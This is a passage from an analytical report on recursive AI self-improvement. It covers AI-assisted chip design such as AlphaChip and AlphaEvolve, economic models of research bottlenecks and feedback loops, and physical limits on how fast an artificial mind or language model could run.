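| 4 | Optical computing | Ran standard networks at about a third of Rubin's 16-bit efficiency | Converting signals; large components |
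| 5 | Reversible computing | Test chip saved about 30% on simple circuits | Recycling energy efficiently at high speed |
| 6 | Superconducting logic | 4-bit processor | Dense memory; cooling |
| 7 | Atom-thin transistors | Simple processors at up to 25 kilohertz | Speed and large-scale manufacturing |
| 8 | Thermodynamic computing | Eight coupled circuits | Scale; suitable AI methods |

The order of the last three is debatable. Chipmakers may well adopt atom-thin transistors before superconducting logic, because their production could fit into existing factories, but the atom-thin circuits demonstrated so far are further than superconducting ones from matching a modern chip.

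The two technologies at the top mostly make moving data more efficient. They still use CMOS switches, so they can't take arithmetic past the CMOS limit. Reversible computing is the most direct way past it, but its best result in a modern manufacturing process is less than a twofold gain.

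## Whether AI can improve its own hardware, and whether it needs to

So far, AI has arranged blocks on chips, simplified one circuit and sped up some of the programs that chips run. People who expect fast self-improvement think it could make a larger contribution by finding a successor to CMOS much sooner than human engineers would.

### Laying out a chip

A chip contains large ready-made blocks called macros, many of them memories, and up to millions of tiny logic cells. Before a factory can make the chip, engineers must decide where each macro goes. A poor arrangement lengthens the wires, which slows signals and wastes energy. There are far too many possible arrangements to check them all, and engineers have worked on the problem for more than fifty years.

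Google's AlphaChip, first described in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learns to place macros by trial and error. It puts them on a grid one at a time, and a simpler program then fills in the logic cells. Each finished layout gets a score for estimated wire length, crowding and congestion, and training makes high-scoring layouts more likely. In 2021 Google reported in *Nature* that the method produced layouts in less than six hours that equaled or beat human ones on power, speed and area. The chip team's layouts in the 2020 paper had taken several weeks.

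Google has since used AlphaChip on several generations of its AI processors, called TPUs. By Google's own measurements, the wires in the blocks AlphaChip placed were about 3% shorter than in the engineers' layouts for the TPU v5e, and about 6% shorter for Trillium, its 2024 processor.

Outside researchers dispute that the method beats older tools. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human experts, a commercial program from the design-software company Cadence, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that moves blocks at random, keeps the moves that help, and accepts harmful ones less and less often. The team completed each layout with a commercial tool before measuring the result. The table shows one of the larger designs, a four-core processor in a 45-nanometre process.

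| Method | AlphaChip's score (lower is better) | Wire length (human layout = 100) | Power (watts) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 128 | 4.57 | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 112 | 4.51 | 896 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's program | 1.02 | 89 | 4.43 | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 100 | 4.47 | under 12 hours |

The human layout has the worst score, but it has shorter wires and uses less power than AlphaChip's layout, so the score AlphaChip learns from is a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality.

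Cheng's team tested three chip designs in each of three manufacturing processes. Annealing got the best score in six of the nine cases, and some version of AlphaChip did in the other three. The pre-trained AlphaChip's layouts missed their timing targets by less than annealing's in six cases but had longer wires in seven. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases.

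Google's researchers had objected that, in an earlier version of this study, the critics did not pre-train AlphaChip, gave it too little computing power and used outdated manufacturing processes. For the updated version, Cheng and colleagues used Google's own pre-trained model, doubled the recommended amount of training and added circuits for a 7-nanometre process. On Google's public test circuit, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's published reference, which suggests that they ran it correctly. Cheng and Kahng have some stake in the result because they helped develop RePlAce, another placement program in the comparison. But their scripts are public, while Google had not released all its data and code by November 2025, so nobody outside the company can repeat its comparison on TPUs.

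Later attempts have not settled the matter. Many researchers have proposed similar learning methods since 2021, but Cheng's team notes that the tests usually use old contest circuits and don't measure the completed chip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still lists AlphaChip's need for a very large number of trial layouts as a weakness.

For self-improvement, the size of the gain matters more than which layout is best. In the table, AlphaChip's layout and the best one differ by only about 3% in power. Better placement can save a chip company time and money, but it contributes almost nothing towards a 130-fold gain in energy efficiency.

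### AlphaEvolve and the design agents

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer code. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

In one case AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still gave correct results, and the company adopted the change for a future TPU. But according to DeepMind's paper, the usual design software also caught the redundancy at a later stage, so the change probably didn't improve the finished chip.

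AlphaEvolve did more for software. It sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites the shorter training run as an early example of AI improving AI. Only Google could check the 1% figure, because it owns both the kernel and the training run.

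The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. An AI has to improve many such parts to make the whole system much faster.

Companies now want AI to do much more of the design work. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip project, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI that designs chips for better AI. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026, but that reflects their hopes rather than what its AI can do. In February 2026 Cadence introduced an agent that writes and tests circuit descriptions. Cadence claims that the agent makes engineers up to ten times as productive at some tasks, which would save them time but not necessarily improve the chips.

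### Design and manufacture

All of these are design tasks, in which AI changes a file and a computer tests the result within hours or days. Manufacturing processes take longer to test. Engineers have to run wafers through real machines to find out whether a new material or etching step works, and an advanced wafer takes about three months to finish. AI may choose better experiments and interpret the results faster, but the wafers still have to be made before there are any results to interpret.

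AI chips have improved recently more through better design than through better manufacturing. Smaller transistors account for only a factor of three in NVIDIA's 5,000-fold gain, so an AI that excelled at design could have achieved most of the rest.

AI would probably find less room to improve hardware in the next decade, because engineers have already made many of the easiest improvements. Getting close to the CMOS limit requires lower voltages, shorter wires and less capacitance. Designers can help with all of these, but much of the progress would have to come from new transistors and materials. AI can speed up design most easily, but the largest remaining gains depend more on manufacturing.

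### Thirteen orders of magnitude from software

AI could also improve itself through better software on existing chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms have already cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could eventually raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. They start with the computation a person uses to learn, which is about 10²⁴ operations over the first 32 years of life if the brain performs 10¹⁵ per second. They compare this with a hypothetical GPT-6, as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, which would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. (This isn't the model that OpenAI released under that name in 2026.) If one operation in training were as useful as one in the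 brain, people would learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than the model, which accounts for the first five of the 13 orders of magnitude.

They then add 4 to 12 more orders of magnitude because the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution could only build what biology allows. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a brain of human size should learn from about 10,000 times more data than a person ever sees, by the rules that apply to AI models, and brains can't reuse one set of connections in many places, as artificial networks can. The total is therefore 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

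Each step is uncertain. Raising or lowering the estimate of the brain's speed a hundredfold changes the total by two orders of magnitude. The first five orders of magnitude also depend on a guess about how much computation current methods would need to match a person. Training GPT-4 took only about 20 times as much computation as this estimate gives for human learning, but GPT-4 could do much less than a person. If today's methods could produce a human-level AI with 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap would be three orders of magnitude.

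The comparison also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while a language model starts from random numbers. Human efficiency may still be reachable, though. The genome is small, so a fairly short set of instructions can evidently produce an efficient learner, but nobody knows how hard it would be to find such a set for a computer.

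Thirteen orders of magnitude is also an estimated ceiling, and progress could stop well below it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one might treat every stopping point up to that ceiling as equally likely, which would make the expected gain half the total, or six to seven orders of magnitude. Even that would be more than two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

A feedback loop can also be real but far too weak to sustain itself. The same paper gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, which saved time for researchers, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as they have recently, using up 13 orders of magnitude of room for improvement will take 27 years. Using it up within a few years would require a much stronger feedback loop.

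### Can researchers replace computation?

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million AIs doing research might propose many new training methods, but they would have to test them on a limited number of chips.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It gives the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu combine research computing *K* and research labour *L* into research effort *F*:

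*F* = (*γK*ᵖ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

Here *γ* is the weight given to computing. Suppose *γ* is one-half, and AI makes research labour a thousand times more plentiful while the number of chips stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
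| 0.89 | 16 times | about 325 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is below 1, extra labour can achieve only a limited amount. AI progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The two estimates of σ come from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and are based on how the companies' computing per employee changed as wages and computing prices changed. One estimate counts all research computing equally. The other counts how many experiments near the size of its largest models the company could run with that computing.

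| Version of the estimate | σ, counting raw computing | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Correcting for other influences with local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

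The two columns differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of an operation fell. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research costs grew, as happens when buyers can replace one input with another. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

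The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second column could be badly wrong because of it. The one-third ratio also looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

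Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar to their main results, but the raw-computing estimate in the last row falls below 1. A value below 1 in principle rules out an explosion driven by labour alone, but this might make little difference for a long time, because research effort could still grow about 325-fold in the example above.

AI researchers might also get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. The second version of the model includes extrapolation from small tests but assumes that AI is no better at it than people are. The most important unknown in this debate is probably how much a very capable researcher could learn from small tests.

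### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between the two versions by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. This happens if

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1.

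They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the first term to 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

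The available evidence suggests that each point a model gains raises research effort by about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, seven points raise research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

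The true figure may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, and a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineering is also only part of research, so doubling engineers' output doesn't double research effort.

But the conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The paper also cites an estimate that all software methods together improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

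The loop is probably also getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared how well the company's models and human researchers chose what to do next in research. The models released in 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

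However, spending more on AI agents that do research doesn't yet produce steady progress. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements and then run out of ideas.

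### Delays, power and buildings

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and adds a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. His model has a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

*R* = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) ÷ rate at which research gets harder.

Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 3% more productive, but slow testing and review cut that gain to 1.5%. If the same improvement makes further progress 1% harder, *R*, the ratio of the two, is 1.5. Improvements build on each other when *R* is above 1 and fade when it is below. In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing *R*, so very fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining.

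The delay limits how fast the loop can amplify an improvement. When *R* is 2, the effect of an improvement can at most double over each delay period, however much research a company does. Burtsev assumes a delay of six months for AI development in general. Three or four years would be more realistic for a loop that depends on designing and making new chips, so the software loop could be six to eight times faster at the same *R*.

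Software progress can still run into a shortage of computing. Burtsev argues that this may happen well before chips reach any fundamental physical limit, because AI also needs power stations, cooling, networks and buildings, which take years to construct. He assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and that the available computing grows by about 28% a year. In his scenario with a weakly self-amplifying loop, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take about 12 years if software were the only limit. If the world starts with twice the computing that human-level AI needs, the shortage of computing lengthens the transition to almost 16 years.

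Burtsev says these numbers are illustrations. The growth rate looks low compared with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued, computing would easily keep up with the 12-year transition. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software makes the same transition in less than six months, and computing would keep up only if the world already had almost 60 times the amount needed for human-level AI. Power and buildings therefore matter most if software improves extremely quickly.

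### If hardware stood still

If chips stopped improving, the growth of AI computing would not immediately end, because companies could keep buying more chips. Price-performance has grown by 36–49% a year, which accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the growth in total computing, measured in doublings. The rest comes from spending. Without better chips, capacity could still more than double each year, as long as investors kept paying and factories and power supplies kept up. Better AI could also bring in more revenue to pay for more chips. Dettmers would reply that this spending can't last, and he may be right.

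A complete halt in computing growth would be more serious, because some software progress may depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms improved pre-training efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and computing) × computing.

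If computing is fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising algorithm quality further, to 1,000, does not increase capability until someone builds more computers.

This dependence may be weaker than past progress suggests. Developers expected to have more computing every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at larger scales. If their computing supply were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that learn more from small training runs, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware may still be possible.

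On present evidence, AI would probably keep improving for years on existing chips, because algorithms are still getting better and developers leave much of their hardware's capacity unused. It is much less certain that this progress could accelerate, because AI systems doing research would have to get far more out of each experiment than people do now. The agents that stopped producing new ideas after spending a few thousand dollars could not yet do that.

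## How fast an artificial mind could run

If AI systems doing research thought much faster than people, they could do years of work in days, even on chips that never improved. Their speed would depend on serial speed, which is how fast one chain of dependent steps runs. More FLOP/s doesn't always help, because extra circuits can't start a step before its inputs exist.

### The million-fold argument

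Nick Bostrom compares the speeds of neurons and computer parts in a chapter of *Superintelligence*, reprinted by AI Impacts as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles per second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster than that. Bostrom adds that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to do many things at once.

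His main example is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave like the original. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his description of an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a person. The emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a falling teacup would seem to it to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

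Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make a more cautious estimate in its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They suppose that a transistor has to switch 1,000 times in a row to do the work of one neural spike. At a billion switches per second and 100 spikes per second, the speed-up is

10⁹ ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

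They say this covers only the information a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if that computation took well over a thousand more sequential steps, but nobody has measured it.

The economist Robin Hanson calculates in *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*, that a program simulating the brain could run about a million times faster than the brain itself. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. The calculation assumes that the program needs 10,000 of those switching times to work out whether a neuron fires. But those circuits were built in laboratories, and at the clock speed of an H100, 10,000 cycles take 5.5 microseconds, which reduces the speed-up to about 3,700.

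These estimates all divide the speed of a switch by the speed of a neuron, and some also allow for multiple switchings per spike. They leave out the time data takes to travel between switches, which accounts for most of the running time of a real machine.

### One fast mind or many copies

Running one mind 10,000 times faster is different from running 10,000 copies of it. If a thesis takes four years of thinking at human speed, the faster mind would finish it in three and a half hours. The copies, running at human speed, would produce 10,000 theses, but the first would still take four years.

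Running more copies of an artificial mind helps only as far as the work can be divided among them. In *GATE*, ten times as many researchers make research only 2.5 times as fast. Researchers who think ten times faster could make it ten times as fast, as long as experiments were not a bottleneck.

Digital copies of a mind might work together better than people do. Bostrom suggests that a billion copies of an AI program could share their memories every hour, so that each knew what the others had learned. He doubts that the first brain emulations could do this, because each brain stores its memories differently. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter on kinds of superintelligence, he thinks the different kinds are good at different tasks, but each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a large group of copies could design a faster machine to run on.

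### An emulated brain

A signal takes roughly 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain. If an emulation ran a million times faster, the signal would have to arrive in 10 nanoseconds. Signals in cables and fibre travel at about 200 million metres per second, so the machine could be at most about 2 metres across.

The brain uses about 20 watts. An equally efficient machine doing the same work a million times faster would use 20 megawatts. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table shows how many processors each speed-up would need, based on that estimate and Rubin's peak 8-bit speed.

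| Speed-up | Time to cross the brain | Distance a signal covers | Power at the brain's efficiency | Rubin processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 2 km | 20 kW | 57 |
| 10,000 | 1 microsecond | 200 m | 200 kW | 570 |
| 100,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 20 m | 2 MW | 5,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 2 m | 20 MW | 57,000 |

At a thousandfold speed-up, neither distance nor heat is a problem, because all the processors would fit in one rack. At a millionfold speed-up, the processors would fill about 800 racks and use about 100 megawatts, but would have to fit into the space of three racks.

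Even with the brain's efficiency, the machine would give off about 5 megawatts of heat per cubic metre. Engineers remove heat faster than that from nuclear reactor cores, but those run at around 300 °C. Better chips couldn't reduce the heat very far if Cannell is right that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the efficiency limit for ordinary computers.

Bostrom used the speed of light to argue that an electronic mind could be much larger than a biological one. For a signal to cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain has to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet. But a machine can't have the full advantage in both size and speed. At the size of a dwarf planet, it would be no faster than a brain at sending signals from end to end, and to be a million times faster, it would have to fit in a small room.

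In practice, network delays would limit an artificial mind's speed long before the speed of light did. If two processors take a microsecond to exchange data, one exchange uses up all the time available at a 10,000-fold speed-up.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* works through the delays for a detailed emulation. It estimates that one brain would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to hold the state of its 170 trillion synapses. (Even 40,000 may be too few, since the memo puts that state at 3 to 5 petabytes and 40,000 H100s hold 3.2.) The emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the processors have to finish a step before any can start the next. The real time available for each step is therefore

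100 microseconds ÷ speed-up.

With 20,000 H100s, the arithmetic for one step takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. At a hundred times, it is one microsecond, about as long as a round trip on the network. The memo therefore puts the top speed at about five times human speed. Its 20,000 processors would use 14 megawatts, not much less than the 20 megawatts of the imagined millionfold machine.

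A better program might beat that limit. Signals between distant parts of the brain take several milliseconds, so processors simulating distant parts wouldn't have to exchange data at every step. But simulations so far fit the estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, found that most simulations of neurons ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology. They thought this was mainly because researchers chose models as large as their computers could handle, and they expected early emulations to run at close to human speed. In 2024 a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs still ran about 120 times slower than a brain.

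Copying a brain neuron by neuron is also an inefficient way to get a mind, so a slow emulation doesn't show that every artificial mind would be slow. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) compares it to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Its example is a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz computer, although less exact imitations had run well on 25-megahertz machines. The essay gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once someone finds the right algorithm. Nobody has found it yet, so this estimate is only a guess.

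### A language model

Clock speed is a poor measure of how fast a language model runs. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the A100 takes about 30 clock cycles to reach its nearest cache and 200 to 350 to reach the next. Multiplying even two small matrices takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds, and a model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of them in sequence for each token. The essay's estimate for such a model is therefore only about 50 tokens per second for each user.

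That limit applied to chips that were kept busy. If a company accepts low utilisation, the 200 multiplications for each token take 4.5 microseconds each, or 0.9 milliseconds in total, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. The remaining obstacle is the time it takes to read the model's weights from memory.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a model reads 50 gigabytes of active weights per token and runs on a chip like Blackwell Ultra, which has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Each token then takes at least 6.25 milliseconds, so one chip produces at most 160 tokens per second for one user.

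Now suppose 64 chips share the reading and must exchange partial results 200 times per token, with a delay of one microsecond each time. Reading takes 0.1 milliseconds per token and the exchanges take 0.2, so the limit rises to a little over 3,000 tokens per second.

| Machine | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | 6.25 | 0 | 160 |
| 64 chips | 0.10 | 0.2 | 3,360 |
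| 64 chips, twice the memory bandwidth | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4,020 |
| 64 chips, half the delay | 0.10 | 0.1 | 5,060 |
| Unlimited chips | almost 0 | 0.2 | 5,000 |

Halving the delay now helps more than doubling the bandwidth, and slightly more than adding any number of chips. The calculation overstates the benefit of adding chips, because it holds the delay at a microsecond however many there are, while in Erdil's formula the delay grows as a model spreads over more chips.

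People speak at about 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second, so 3,360 tokens per second is about a thousand times the speed of speech. At a million times the speed of speech, an artificial mind would produce one token every 0.3 microseconds. With 200 exchanges per token, each exchange would have to take 1.5 nanoseconds, the time a signal takes to travel 30 centimetres.

Speech is a reasonable measure of how fast people express thoughts. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second. Speech carries about 12 bits per second, assuming roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate for English. But a model that produces tokens a thousand times faster than a person talks doesn't necessarily solve problems a thousand times faster, because the amount of thinking per token varies. A model may write thousands of tokens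 to solve a problem that a person solves at a glance, or answer in one second a question that would take a person a day.

Developers can also get more than one token from each pass through a model. In speculative decoding, a small model generates the next few tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. Diffusion models start with a text of blanks and fill in many at each pass, so a thousand tokens might take ten passes instead of a thousand. *16 posts tagged "llm-performance"* (Willison, 2026) reports at least 500 tokens per second from Google's DiffusionGemma on a free service. These methods raise the limit in the table without faster hardware, provided the quality of the text doesn't drop.

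### The fastest models of 2026

The highest speed on a well-known model comes from a chip made by the Canadian company Taalas. Willison reports that the chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at 17,000 tokens per second. The chip is built around that one model and can't run any other, and it stores each parameter in only 3 or 6 bits.

NVIDIA reports the highest independently measured speed in the table below. Its Groq 3 LPX system runs Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on 256 chips that together hold everything in 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second with a 100,000-token prompt, and NVIDIA measured 4,767 in its own test on coding problems. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covered the results in August and says that, according to NVIDIA, the system is already in production.

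Much of that speed comes from shorter delays. Before an ordinary network sends data, it has to choose a path, synchronise the two ends and settle conflicts between chips that need the same link. For the small messages in decode, this can take longer than sending the data. In NVIDIA's system, a compiler plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips can skip those steps. A chip also starts sending a result as soon as the first 320 bytes are ready.

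Larger models are slower. Miller (2026), in *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark*, reports 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on Cerebras' wafer-sized chips, which was 6.7 times as fast as the best GPU service and 23 times the average. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, Amazon claims up to 2,200 tokens per second for its coding model Ergo when a new chip with on-chip memory handles decode, and a little over 400 without that chip. The open-source project vLLM reports 230 tokens per second for DeepSeek V3.2 on a service that uses its software, more than four times the speed of most providers.

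| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second | Compared with speech | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas | 17,000 | 5,100 times | Taalas |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,000 times | Artificial Analysis |
| Ergo | not given | Trainium3 and Trainium3SR | 2,200 | 660 times | Amazon |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | not given | Cerebras | over 1,200 | 360 times | OpenAI |
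| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | 290 times | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | GPUs | 230 | 70 times | DigitalOcean |

Most people use much slower systems. NVIDIA says the most popular tools for AI agents run at about 60 tokens per second, or 18 times the speed of speech.

Top speeds have risen much more slowly than the total amount of AI computing. In October 2024, Cerebras ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at about 2,000 tokens per second. In May 2025, it reached 2,522 on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 1,038 for NVIDIA's Blackwell, according to a press release on Business Wire. The models differ too much for a precise comparison, since a newer model may use more of its parameters for each token. But if serial speed had doubled every year, records from 2024 and 2025 wouldn't still look competitive.

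Chip designers may have paid too little attention to delay until recently. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* describes a processor that OpenAI designed partly to reduce communication delays. OpenAI claims the chip has 1.7 to 3.6 times less delay than NVIDIA's previous systems, but it hasn't compared the chip with NVIDIA's newer Rubin systems, and large-scale production isn't due until 2027.

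### What speed costs

The example with 64 chips also shows why companies rarely run a model as fast as they can. Together, the chips produce 3,360 tokens per second for one user. If each chip could hold the whole model, they could instead run 64 copies at 160 tokens per second each, or 10,240 in total. Making one copy 21 times faster cuts total output by two-thirds. Letting several users share each chip would widen the gap.

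Faster versions of the same model also sell for higher prices. Willison notes that Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot sold a version of Kimi K2 that was four times as fast, at first for twice the normal price and later for four times. These prices reflect how much customers will pay for a quick answer as well as what it costs to provide one.

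Hanson expected the cost of running an emulated brain to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to what he calls the "top cheap" speed. Beyond that, cost would rise faster than speed. He also considered very slow minds. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an emulation's speed halves the computing it needs but doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Once memory is the main cost, slowing the emulation further saves very little.

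Memory is already the main cost of today's detailed emulations. The brain emulation memo estimates that 20,000 H100s would cost about $40,000 per hour, or $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of human-equivalent work. The same processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A company that wanted more research done would almost certainly choose the copies and pay for extra speed only where one step was holding up the rest.

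### What fast thought can't hurry

Suppose a research project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. A researcher who thinks ten times faster finishes in about six and a half months, which is already almost all of the possible saving. Thinking a thousand times faster reduces the thinking to four hours, and a million times faster reduces it to 16 seconds, but in both cases the project still takes six months because of the experiments.

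According to Computertrends, groups of AI agents used by Amazon's chip team took about a week to do design work that had taken engineers months, and produced a circuit almost 30% more energy-efficient. This is Amazon's own account, and it concerns one circuit. However quickly agents finish a design, a factory still needs about three months to finish an advanced wafer, which is 250 years of thinking time for a mind running at a thousand times human speed.

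Brain emulation would be hard to speed up, even for a superintelligent AI. The memo estimates that such an AI, starting from today's science, would need six months to emulate a human brain if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year. It would first have to grow neurons in a laboratory to learn how they change over time, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. Then it would have to test the method on at least one mouse. Preparing a human brain for scanning takes several weeks of chemistry.

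Someone who expects fast progress could reply that a fast mind would use the waiting time to look for a quicker method. In one week, a mind running at a million times human speed would have about 19,000 years to do this. It could replace some experiments with simulations, run others side by side and choose each one far more carefully. This would probably save a lot of time in fields where people run many badly chosen experiments. It would save less where nobody knows the relevant facts, because more thinking can't supply a missing measurement. According to the memo, even an AI with excellent simulations would probably need at least one batch of real neurons to check them.

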